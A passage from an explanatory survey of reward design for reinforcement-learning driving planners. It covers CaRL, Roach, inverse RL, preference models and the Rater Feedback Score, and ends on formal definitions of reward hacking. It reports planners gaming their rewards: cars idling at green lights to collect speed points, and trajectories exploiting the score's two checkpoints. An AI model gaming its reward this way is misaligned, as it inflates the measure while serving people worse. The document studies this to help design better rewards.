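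The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. CARLA's 2017 reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, which is a change in potential if $\Phi$ is minus the number of metres remaining. Yet, as the table of published rewards showed, a crash halfway along a 1 km route scores about 500 points more than parking. For progress to serve only as a hint, the last step would have to bring the potential to 0 however the drive ended. This would give the crashed car another 500 points and the parked car another 1,000, so every drive would get the same 1,000 points of shaping and only the true reward would distinguish them.

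Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a planner given such a hint makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with better estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. The hint therefore acts as a good first guess that experience can correct, whereas a permanent bonus for lane-keeping stays in the reward however much the planner learns.

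The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, and it can't fix a bad true reward. The classical version also requires a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the guidance in modern systems often changes during training. Other researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that vary with time. But according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one changed the best policy in some cases. The critics who discovered this proposed reducing the shaping to zero by the end of training instead.

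### A reward built on finishing the route

Another solution is to drop most of the hints. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner with a reward based mainly on how much of the route it completes:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in step $t$, so a full drive is worth at most 100 points. Each soft penalty $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for that step:

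| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being on course to collide within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Breaking any of six comfort limits | Falls from 1 to 0.5 if all six are broken |

A major failure ends the drive, and the car loses any reward it could still have collected. These failures are colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and hardly moving for 90 seconds. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

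Jaeger and colleagues compared this formula with the reward of Roach, a widely used CARLA planner from 2021. Roach's reward adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and direction, all of which come from a hand-written driving program. They tested both at two *mini-batch* sizes, meaning the number of recorded steps that the training method uses for each adjustment to the network. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

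| Training reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Each figure averages five training runs. With the larger mini-batch, cars trained with the Roach reward stood still on many routes. A stationary car scores well on position and direction if it is in the right place and facing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a planner get past this behavior.

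The trap may be less severe than the score of 2 suggests. All the runs used 10 million steps of driving, so the larger mini-batch allowed only a quarter as many adjustments. By the end, the Roach-trained cars had begun to accelerate but not yet to steer, and longer training might have helped. Results with the CaRL reward improved despite the same reduction in adjustments, though, which counts in its favour. The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, differ by less than the typical variation between Roach's own runs.

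The bigger advantage is that large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, and it scored 64. The comparable planner trained on 10 million steps scored 31. This was below 38 because they had also given the planner a wider view of the road, which made learning harder at first. Roach scored 22 with its published settings, but it was trained on a thirtieth as much data as CaRL. Nobody reported training the Roach reward at the larger scale, so the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. A planner with hand-written rules and extra information about the test scenarios scored highest, at 73.

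### Waiting at green lights

Some cars trained with the Roach reward learned to stop at a green light and stay there. The desired speed at a red light is 0, so a stationary car earns the maximum speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones.

Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5. The car earns 1 point for every tenth of a second at the desired speed, which is zero while the light is red, and nothing while it waits at green. A car that never leaves the light earns 300 of a possible 350 points per cycle, with no risk of a collision. Driving on could earn slightly more, but only if the car already drives well, which an untrained car does not.

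Many of the cars eventually stopped waiting, but some of the behavior remained. In one example, a fully trained car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, which gave the light more time to turn red, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it.

The loophole exists because the speed bonus is given again at every step, like the bicycle's points for each lap. CaRL's reward for progress can't build up that way because the whole route is worth only 100 points, and the car earns none of them by waiting.

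Another problem with the Roach reward is that a planner rewarded for following a program's decisions has little chance to improve on them. The hand-written program behind the reward chose the car's lane in advance, and training ended a drive if the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from that lane. The cars therefore changed lane at fixed points regardless of traffic. Some stopped on a fast road to wait for a gap, and others drove into a vehicle in the next lane.

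### What a short formula leaves out

CaRL's formula still rewards a driving habit. Jaeger and colleagues say that it specifies only what to do, not how to do it, but they kept a penalty for leaving the lane centre. Without that penalty, the car learned to drive but treated the road as one wide surface with no lanes. If the car straddles the lane marking for 30 metres of a 1 km route to pass a cyclist, it loses 3 points. The formula therefore still penalises a reasonable manoeuvre, though the loss is now small and limited.

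This reward also fails the basic test of ranking staying parked above crashing. A car that crashes halfway along its route scores 49, while one that stays parked scores 0. Near the destination, a collision lowers the score by little more than the terminal penalty of 1 point, which Jaeger and colleagues kept small so that policies early in training would not learn to avoid driving.

The formula is weakest on comfort. In CARLA, it penalises braking only above 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can manage, whereas passengers in the experiments described earlier were comfortable at 0.5 to 1.3 m/s². Jaeger and colleagues chose loose limits because nobody had measured comfortable driving for CARLA's simulated cars, and they acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. The formula also has no term for courtesy, so a car that never lets anyone merge loses no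 reward, provided it avoids a near miss.

Drives on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, last exactly 15 seconds. Under this formula, a car that finished its route early could earn no more reward, so planners drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The team added a bonus for every step without a major failure, worth up to 60 of the 100 points. They also tried adding the time-to-collision, comfort and speed terms to progress instead of multiplying progress by them. With that reward and twice the training data, the overall score rose from 91.3 to 93.9, and the comfort score from 89 to 97. But the same kind of reward made driving worse in early CARLA tests, because a car could collect the added points by standing still.

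Some of this disagreement comes from confusing a short reward formula with one that rewards results. Discomfort is a result, since the passenger feels it whether or not the car arrives, so leaving it out makes the formula shorter but no closer to what people want. Staying in the middle of the lane is different because hardly anyone cares about it except as a way to avoid collisions and surprises. Designers can test each term by asking whether anyone would still want it if the rest of the drive came out the same. Smooth braking passes this test, while a penalty for every lane change mostly fails it.

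### A hundred billion steps of practice

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared a simple reward with a complex one, using far more training. It trained a network on each for 100 billion steps, counting every simulated car separately, in traffic made up of copies of that network. The simple reward covered reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one added comfort, speed, lane position and direction.

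The researchers then put the planners among unfamiliar drivers in 1,000 difficult scenes. The planner with the simple reward did as follows:

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached the goal | Comfort (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5% | 96.9% | 25 |
| Rule-based cars that follow their lane | 4.0% | 80.2% | 28 |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% | 29 |

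The collision rate rose eightfold among the rule-based cars, and further training didn't steadily reduce it. The figure for replayed humans overstates the problem, because recorded cars can't react to the planner. But the rule-based cars do react, so the planner had learned habits suited to driving among copies of itself.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was even wider with the complex reward. This is evidence against the idea that more reward terms produce more adaptable driving, but it doesn't show that the extra terms widened the gap. The complex reward also had a base collision penalty six times as large, and each reward had only one network, so chance differences in training could have contributed.

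The comfort scores are very low. The score depends on how often the car breaks three limits: 3 m/s² for accelerating or braking, 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk. A score of 28 means the car broke more than two of the three limits per step on average. Some of the roughness may come from the controls, which offered only 7 levels of acceleration and 13 steering angles.

The paper gives no comfort scores for the planner with the complex reward, so its results don't directly show how much a comfort term would have helped. The closest evidence comes from another network, trained to drive in different styles depending on its reward weights. It drove less comfortably with a comfort weight of zero than with a positive one, though other weights changed too. It also collided slightly more often in its most cautious style than in its normal one, which the researchers attribute to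 hesitation in dense traffic.

They also tried training with the simple reward and accounting for driving quality later. Their combined planner uses hand-written rules by default. When every option under those rules fails, it scores the trained network's eight most likely actions for safety, progress, comfort and lane position. Among the rule-based cars, this cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% and raised the comfort score from 28 to 46, but it also reduced the share of scenes in which the planner reached the goal from 80% to 67%.

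## Taking the reward from people: demonstrations, comparisons and passenger settings

Designers chose the weights in every formula discussed so far. They could instead infer them from how people drive or which rides people prefer, or let passengers set some of them.

### Working backwards from recorded driving

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a way of driving that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the driving and looks for a reward function that explains it. A typical method works like this:

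1. Record people driving, and list attributes they may care about, such as delay and risk.
2. Guess a weight for each attribute.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights.
4. Compare that policy with the recording. If it leaves cyclists less room than the people did, raise the weight on risk.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy drives like the people in the recording.

Suppose a driver comes up behind a cyclist and has three options, with invented numbers:

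| Option | Cyclist's risk of serious injury (per ten million) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 8 | 0 s |
| Pass with more room | 3 | 2 s |
| Wait behind | 1 | 10 s |

The driver passes with more room. Let the cost of each option be its delay plus $w$ times its risk, so that $w$ is the number of seconds the driver would give up to remove one chance in ten million of injuring the cyclist. Passing with more room costs less than passing close if

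$$2 + 3w < 8w, \qquad \text{so } w > 0.4$$

and less than waiting if

$$2 + 3w < 10 + w, \qquad \text{so } w < 4$$

Any weight between 0.4 and 4 is consistent with the choice. Across that range, the delay that counts as much as a serious injury varies from 46 to 463 days.

Recording the same choice a thousand times wouldn't narrow the range, but recording a choice in a different situation might. If the same driver gives up 3 seconds at a crossing to reduce the risk by 2 in ten million, then $w$ must be above 1.5.

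*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why behaviour alone can't determine the reward. A reward that is the same for every action makes all driving equally good, so it fits any recording. Doubling every weight doesn't change any choices. The recorded driving may also be the best possible under two quite different formulas, as it is here with weights of 2 and 3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that some of this ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

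Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that observing people in sufficiently different environments can reveal their reward up to a constant, if they choose according to a model in which better actions are more likely but not certain. This is a reason to record the same drivers in towns, on motorways and in car parks.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because any reward with the same best policies will do. This is enough only while the car meets situations like the recorded ones. Weights of 2 and 3 lead to the same choices about the cyclist and the crossing, but to different choices about whether to give up 2.5 seconds to remove a risk of one in ten million.

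The inference also depends on what the driver believed about the risks. If the driver thought they were half their true size, the choice made while behind the cyclist would imply a weight between 0.8 and 8. A method that assumed the driver knew the true risks would underestimate how much the driver cared about the cyclist, and the planner would copy the driver's mistake.

### What recordings leave out

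Recorded driving contains almost no crashes. Cusumano-Towner et al. cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. Thirty hours of driving at 50 km/h covers 1,500 km, so it has about a 0.2% chance of including one. If nobody crashes in the recording, a collision penalty of 1,000 may fit it just as well as a penalty of 100,000. The method then has to learn about danger from the safety margins people keep. Even difficult situations short of a crash are rare. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and challenging situations and found them in about 0.03% of the distance.

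One alternative is to write the collision penalty by hand and use recordings only to teach the car how people behave in traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their planner 1 point for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and no other rewards. When trained only by self-play, the planner sometimes drove through narrow gaps.

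The team then trained a small network to copy human driving and added a penalty for departing from it. The training method minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, D(\text{human copy},\ \text{planner})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ falls as the planner learns to earn more reward, $D$ measures how far its action probabilities are from those of the human copy, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. In 10,000 test scenes with replayed human traffic, the planners did as follows:

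| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Using just half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But the planner also left the road more than twice as often, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The other cars in the test replayed recorded driving and couldn't react to the planner, so the test favors planners that do what the recorded drivers expected.

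Cornelisse and colleagues present their method as a replacement for Gigaflow's reward, which has nine separately tuned terms. *SPACeR* (2025) follows a similar idea but uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour. With either method, nobody can read from the trained network how much risk it will accept to save a second, as they could from a written formula. Both methods also make the car drive more like people do, although passengers in the studies described earlier tended to prefer calmer driving.

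### The written formula as a clue

The designer's own formula can also serve as a kind of demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the proxy reward as evidence about the intended goal, rather than as the goal itself. The reasoning is that designers usually keep a formula because it produced good driving where they tested it. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote and $w$ for the intended ones, the model is

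$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G_w(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here $G_w(\tilde w)$ is how well the car drives in the test environment, judged by the intended weights, when it optimises the written ones. A larger $\beta$ means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of intended weights.

Suppose a designer tests a planner only on dry roads and writes a reward formula with no penalty for driving through floodwater. The intended penalty might be 0, 10 or 100 points, and the software starts by treating all three as equally likely. The formula would have made the car drive equally well on the test roads whichever penalty was right, so it gives no evidence about which one the designer intended, and the probabilities stay at one-third each.

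The car then reaches a flooded street, where driving through would save 5 points of delay. An ordinary planner treats the missing penalty as 0 and drives in. A planner using inverse reward design calculates an average penalty of about 37 points and takes the detour. If the test roads had included floods and the designer had still written no penalty, the low value would have become more likely.

In the 2017 method, the system plans to avoid situations where the intended reward is very uncertain. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system can also ask the user about these situations, and the approach reduced reward hacking in experiments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward formula for each environment, such as one for a motorway and one for a car park, and infers a single intended reward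 from all of them.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the method assumes the written formula leads to nearly ideal behaviour in the training environment. That is a strong assumption in driving, where several published formulas scored a crash above staying parked. The software also needs floodwater on its list of attributes, because it can't be uncertain about how to value a flooded street if it can't tell one from a dry street.

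### Asking which ride was better

People can often say which of two rides they preferred even if they can't put a number on either. The usual way to turn such choices into weights is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring ride A to ride B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%.

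Say a ride's score is minus its length in minutes, minus $w$ for each hard brake. The weight $w$ is then the number of extra minutes a passenger would accept to avoid one hard brake. A passenger makes three choices between a faster ride and a smoother one with one fewer hard brake:

| Extra time for the smoother ride | Passenger chooses | Probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Smoother ride | $1/(1+e^{-(w-1)})$ |
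| 2 minutes | Smoother ride | $1/(1+e^{-(w-2)})$ |
| 4 minutes | Faster ride | $1/(1+e^{-(4-w)})$ |

Multiplying the three probabilities shows how well each value of $w$ explains all the answers:

| $w$ (minutes per hard brake) | Probability of all three answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 3.2 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.25 |

The best fit is about 3.2 minutes per hard brake, though three answers leave anything from 2 to 5 quite plausible. (A fuller version would also estimate how consistently the passenger chooses, rather than assume that a one-minute advantage wins 73% of the time.)

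The third answer is needed because the passenger chose the smoother ride in the first two. With only those choices, a larger $w$ would always fit better and the estimate would grow without limit. The crash penalty is hard to estimate for the same reason. Nearly everyone will prefer a ride without a crash, so their answers show that the penalty should be large but not how large. To find an upper limit, researchers would need people to accept a slightly higher risk in return for a quicker trip, but a pair of video clips can't show the difference between one chance in a million and one in ten million.

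Comparisons between rides also can't show whether a ride was worth taking. Adding 100 points to every ride's score leaves the differences between rides the same, so the formula still predicts the same answers to every comparison. But it would make driving score much higher than staying parked, and that gap determines how many crashes the formula accepts.

### Ratings of five-second plans

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset collects human judgements of driving on a larger scale. It contains 4,021 segments of unusual driving. For some of them, trained raters picked the moment when the car had to make an important decision, chose three possible five-second trajectories and rated each one from 0 to 10. A trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

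These deductions are also weights. The deduction for an unsafe manoeuvre equals those for one unnecessary brake and one hesitation combined, although raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

The *Rater Feedback Score* compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones. At 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds, it gives the planner

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

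- $s$ is the rating of the human-rated trajectory.
- $\Delta_{\text{along}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{across}}$ are the planner's distances from it, along and across its direction of travel.
- $\tau_{\text{along}}$ and $\tau_{\text{across}}$ are the tolerances. At 11 m/s or more, they are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. They shrink to half that at very low speeds.

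At both 3 and 5 seconds, the planner gets the highest result among the three rated trajectories. Its score is the average of the two results, with a minimum of 4. If a planner is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 and far from the other two, it gets 3.2 points at 3 seconds and 10 points at 5 seconds, for a score of 6.6.

This is a better guide to good driving than distance from the recorded human drive, which counts every alternative as a mistake. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 planners submitted to the benchmark. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the recorded human drives scored 8.13, so raters often saw a better option than the one the driver took.

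But the tolerances are wide for a city street. If a rated trajectory passes a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare at the 3-second point, a planner that drives 0.9 metres closer leaves only 30 centimetres and still gets full marks there. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that is much too slow can score the same as one that hits someone.

The raters judged five seconds of driving on a screen, so they couldn't feel a jolt or become carsick. They could also see what other road users did next in the recording, which might make a risky move look safe because nothing happened to be coming.

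### Closing two loopholes before training

A score that works for comparing finished planners may be a poor training reward. Lu and colleagues found two ways a planner could raise the Rater Feedback Score without driving better:

- **Only two moments count.** A trajectory can swerve at 4 seconds and lose nothing, as long as it is in the right place at 3 and 5 seconds.
- **Only the most favourable comparison counts.** A planner can learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to imitate in the training scenes, even if it learns little that applies elsewhere.

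They changed the training reward to check the trajectory every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the highest result with a weighted average over the rated trajectories:

$$\tilde R = \sum_p \frac{e^{0.3\,y_p}}{\sum_q e^{0.3\,y_q}}\; y_p\, d_p$$

Here $y_p$ is a trajectory's rating, and $d_p$ is 1 if the planner is within tolerance of that trajectory and falls toward 0 farther away. For ratings of 10, 8 and 4, the weights are 58%, 32% and 10%. A planner that matches only the best trajectory gets 5.8 points, down from 10 under the original score, and one that matches only the second-best gets 2.6, down from 8. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to an easy target.

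The planner also had to propose a wide range of plans, because 16 nearly identical ones would give the raters' scores nothing to distinguish. For each scene, it therefore produced two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, including braking, turning and changing lane. Lu and colleagues trained it on 338 rated sequences and tested it on 100 others, using the original score for the test:

| Training reward | Best score on the 100 test sequences |
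|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.696 |
| Original score | 7.990 |
| Five time points | 7.965 |
| Weighted average | 8.147 |
| Both changes | 8.211 |

(The paper's abstract gives the starting score as 7.681.)

Training on the original score, even with its loopholes, produced more than half of the improvement. The weighted average accounted for most of the rest. Checking more time points alone made no useful difference, but the test still measured driving only at 3 and 5 seconds, so it couldn't detect improvements in between. The differences are small for 100 sequences, and the team chose each version's best training checkpoint by its score on those same sequences, which inflates all the results.

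Another version of the planner was trained with only one predicted manoeuvre per scene. Its score kept rising on the training sequences but fell on the test sequences, a decline that would have been missed without separate test scenes.

### One planner with adjustable weights

Methods based on driving or ratings usually produce one reward for everybody, but a passenger may want to hurry on Monday and sleep on Friday. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the rewards for different goals separate instead of adding them up in advance. A designer can then train one policy for many weightings, an approach called *reward conditioning*:

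1. Before each training drive, the software picks random weights.
2. The policy receives those weights as an input, along with the state of the road.
3. The training method scores the drive using the same weights.
4. After training, a passenger or engineer chooses the weights, and the policy drives accordingly without further training.

The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the set of chosen weights. In the CARLA simulator, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, used a reward that amounts to

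$$r = r_{\text{core}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{aggressive}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{comfort}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{speed}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The core reward covers collisions, staying on the road, speed limits and progress, and passengers can't change it. The four style weights add up to 1.

The settings worked as intended. More weight on speed made the car faster, more weight on comfort reduced speed and jerk, and more weight on aggressiveness increased acceleration and jerk. In one right turn, sideways acceleration reached 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive style and 0.9 m/s² in the comfortable one. Even the comfortable style exceeded the 0.64 m/s² at which sideways motion stopped feeling "good" in the pulse experiment described earlier.

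The car drove poorly. Averaged over all styles, it completed 57% of its route and had a driving score of 42 out of 100, in a task that ignored traffic lights. The reported collision rates are averages over 540 combinations of weights, so they don't show whether the aggressive style crashed more often. The study shows that the car changed its style, but no passengers took part, so it didn't test whether anybody would like the result.

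### Gigaflow and its successors

Gigaflow used the same technique mainly to create varied traffic. Each simulated road user had its own random weights for collisions, comfort, red lights and other terms, and had access to its own weights but not anyone else's. The policy therefore had to cope with neighbours that might be cautious or reckless. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits this with making Gigaflow's policy robust among unfamiliar drivers, but notes that the designer must then choose the range of weights instead of the weights themselves.

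Cusumano-Towner et al. tested how the weights affected Gigaflow's routes and manoeuvres. The setting for the car's preferred side of the lane had the most influence, and comfort ranked fourth. Lowering the red-light weight made the car more likely to run red lights to reach its other goals. They also suggest adjusting the weights after training until the car drives like an ideal recorded driver, which would be a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning.

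Gigaflow's average of 17.5 years between incidents came from a test in which every simulated driver had weights that put safety first, so it doesn't show how safe one cautious car would be among reckless ones.

In the follow-up in Tartu, Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random collision weight between 0 and 1. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected if the weight made no difference. The other car's weight mattered little. One car with a low weight was therefore enough to raise the risk of a collision, and nearby cars had only a limited ability to avoid one.

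Other projects in 2026 brought the method closer to use in cars that rely on cameras. *Pictura* (2026) simulates each road user's view and gives each one the reward weights that apply to it. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a planner with random reward weights and exact information about the traffic, then used it to teach a second planner that sees the traffic only through images. In a realistic simulator, the second planner completed 50.1% of its routes on average, about the same as the best rival trained on human driving (49.8%). Its listed inputs are images, the car's own motion and a navigation command, so passengers apparently couldn't adjust its driving style.

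### Fast, comfortable or stop

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that takes spoken requests. A language model turns each request into one of three commands: fast, comfort or stop. The software then switches between two separately trained policies, one for fast driving and one for comfort. Both policies obey the stop command. If safety rules prevent the car from doing what the passenger asked, another language model explains why. The policies control only the car's speed, on a simulated road with one lane in each direction.

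The fast and comfort rewards share some terms and differ in others:

| Term | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, red lights and pedestrian crossings | Same | Same |
| Low time to collision | Weight 2 | Weight 2 |
| Efficient following distance | Weight 3 | Weight 1.5 |
| Speed, as a share of the limit | Weight 3 | Weight 1.5 |
| Jerk | No penalty | Minus jerk squared |

Adjusting the driving style changes the trade-off between style and safety, even though the safety terms are fixed. Going from a steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² within one second incurs a 9-point penalty in comfort mode and none in fast mode. Half a second from a collision, the time-to-collision penalty is only about 2.8 points per step, so in comfort mode hard braking depends on the much larger collision penalty.

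The braking threshold derived earlier, $c/C$, shows why this happens in any weighted sum. If a passenger doubles the weight on comfort, the penalty $c$ for a hard brake doubles, and so does the reduction in crash risk needed to justify braking. The passenger's setting therefore changes the danger to pedestrians even though the designer has kept the collision penalty $C$ fixed. Comfort mode may still be safer overall if the car slows earlier and rarely needs to brake hard, but that has to be measured.

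The stop command goes further, rewarding standing still and penalising holding speed or accelerating, with no term for collisions or traffic behind. That may be reasonable in an emergency on an empty street, but a nervous passenger could also say "stop" when a lorry is behind the car.

### What passengers should be able to change

A passenger has a good claim to decide things that affect mainly the passenger. Few driving settings are that private:

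| Setting | Who else it affects | Reasonable control for the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of ordinary braking and cornering | Few people, if the car starts braking early | Free choice, but with no effect on emergency braking |
| Cruising speed | Anyone the car might hit | Slower than a fixed maximum, within reason |
| Following distance | People in the car ahead | Longer than a fixed minimum |
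| Red lights, collision risk, room for pedestrians and cyclists | People outside the car | None |

To maintain this division, designers should fix a limit on risk as well as the collision weight, as in the earlier example of the car passing a school. In this section's first example, a passenger in a great hurry, with a weight of 0.1 on risk, would choose to pass close to the cyclist, but a limit of 4 chances in ten million would make the car leave more room. A cautious passenger, with a weight of 5, would have the car wait behind the cyclist. Both passengers get a ride closer to what they want, and neither can expose the cyclist to a risk above the limit.

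People who drive themselves already make these choices, but they also bear responsibility for them, and a single setting in a large fleet could affect thousands of cyclists a day. Designers can check how much danger each setting adds by reporting collisions separately for every style, including the worst combination of weights, instead of averaging across styles.

Pedestrians have no settings to adjust, and the Tartu planner had no reward for letting them cross. It stopped in 39% of test scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. It gave way in 85% of scenes where one was already crossing, but mostly by passing behind them rather than stopping. A passenger might still rate such a ride highly because it was quick and nobody got hurt.

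Researchers could ask pedestrians too, by showing them pairs of clips filmed from the pavement and fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to their choices. The fitted model would express the pedestrians' side of the trade-off in the same form as the passenger's. Someone would still have to decide how much each side counts, and it shouldn't be the passenger.

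## How planners score well while driving worse

A planner can raise its score by driving better, or by driving in a way that the formula rates more highly than people would. The cars that collected points by waiting at green lights did the latter, as does a planner that swerves between the two moments when the Rater Feedback Score checks its position.

### Telling reward hacking from poor learning

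Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea of reward hacking exact by comparing policies. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy reward and $J_{\text{goal}}$ its expected return under a formula that captures the intended goal. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi') < J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$$

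Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the driving worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly. The proxy must correlate with the intended goal under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the intended goal than the base policy.

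Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies it to cases where training on a proxy for the intended goal at first improves results on that goal, but past some point makes them worse.

These invented scores show how the definitions differ:

| Policy | Proxy reward | Intended goal |
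|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60 | 60 |
| Early in training | 40 | 40 |
| Halfway | 80 | 75 |
| Late | 90 | 65 |
| Very late | 95 | 45 |

The early policy drives badly, but its proxy score is also low, so it isn't reward hacking, and more training may fix it. Between the halfway and late policies, the score rises while the driving gets worse, which fits Goodhart's law and shows that the proxy is hackable. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, only the very late policy counts as reward hacking, because the late policy still drives better than the base policy.

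When a trained car drives badly, its return is the first thing to check, because a low return suggests the car learned poorly, while a high one suggests the reward formula is flawed.

The check isn't perfect. The cars at the green light were trained on a bad formula and also learned it imperfectly, since driving on could have earned slightly more reward. A policy can also earn a high return in training and then fail on roads unlike those it trained on, and the formula may not be the cause.

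### Almost any proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy reward is unhackable, because the robot can't raise its score while lowering the number of clean rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

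If the robot can act at random some of the time, the proxy that seemed safe, the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, is hackable. One policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days. Another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy earns more proxy reward, 0.5 to 0.4, though the owner would much prefer the second, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended goal does, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds if only policies with nearly the highest score are considered. If the set of policies is finite, such as those that never act at random, a useful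 unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it.

By this standard, practically every driving score is hackable, since none ranks all possible policies exactly as people would. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which scores are dangerous. A score counts as hackable even if its only disagreements with people's rankings are tiny or involve policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

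### What happens to the things a score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a score that omits some of the attributes people care about. In their model, attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing one always frees resources for another. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce it further and raise the score.

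They also prove that the damage can outweigh any benefit under two further conditions. Increasing any attribute must eventually require giving up more than the increase is worth, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

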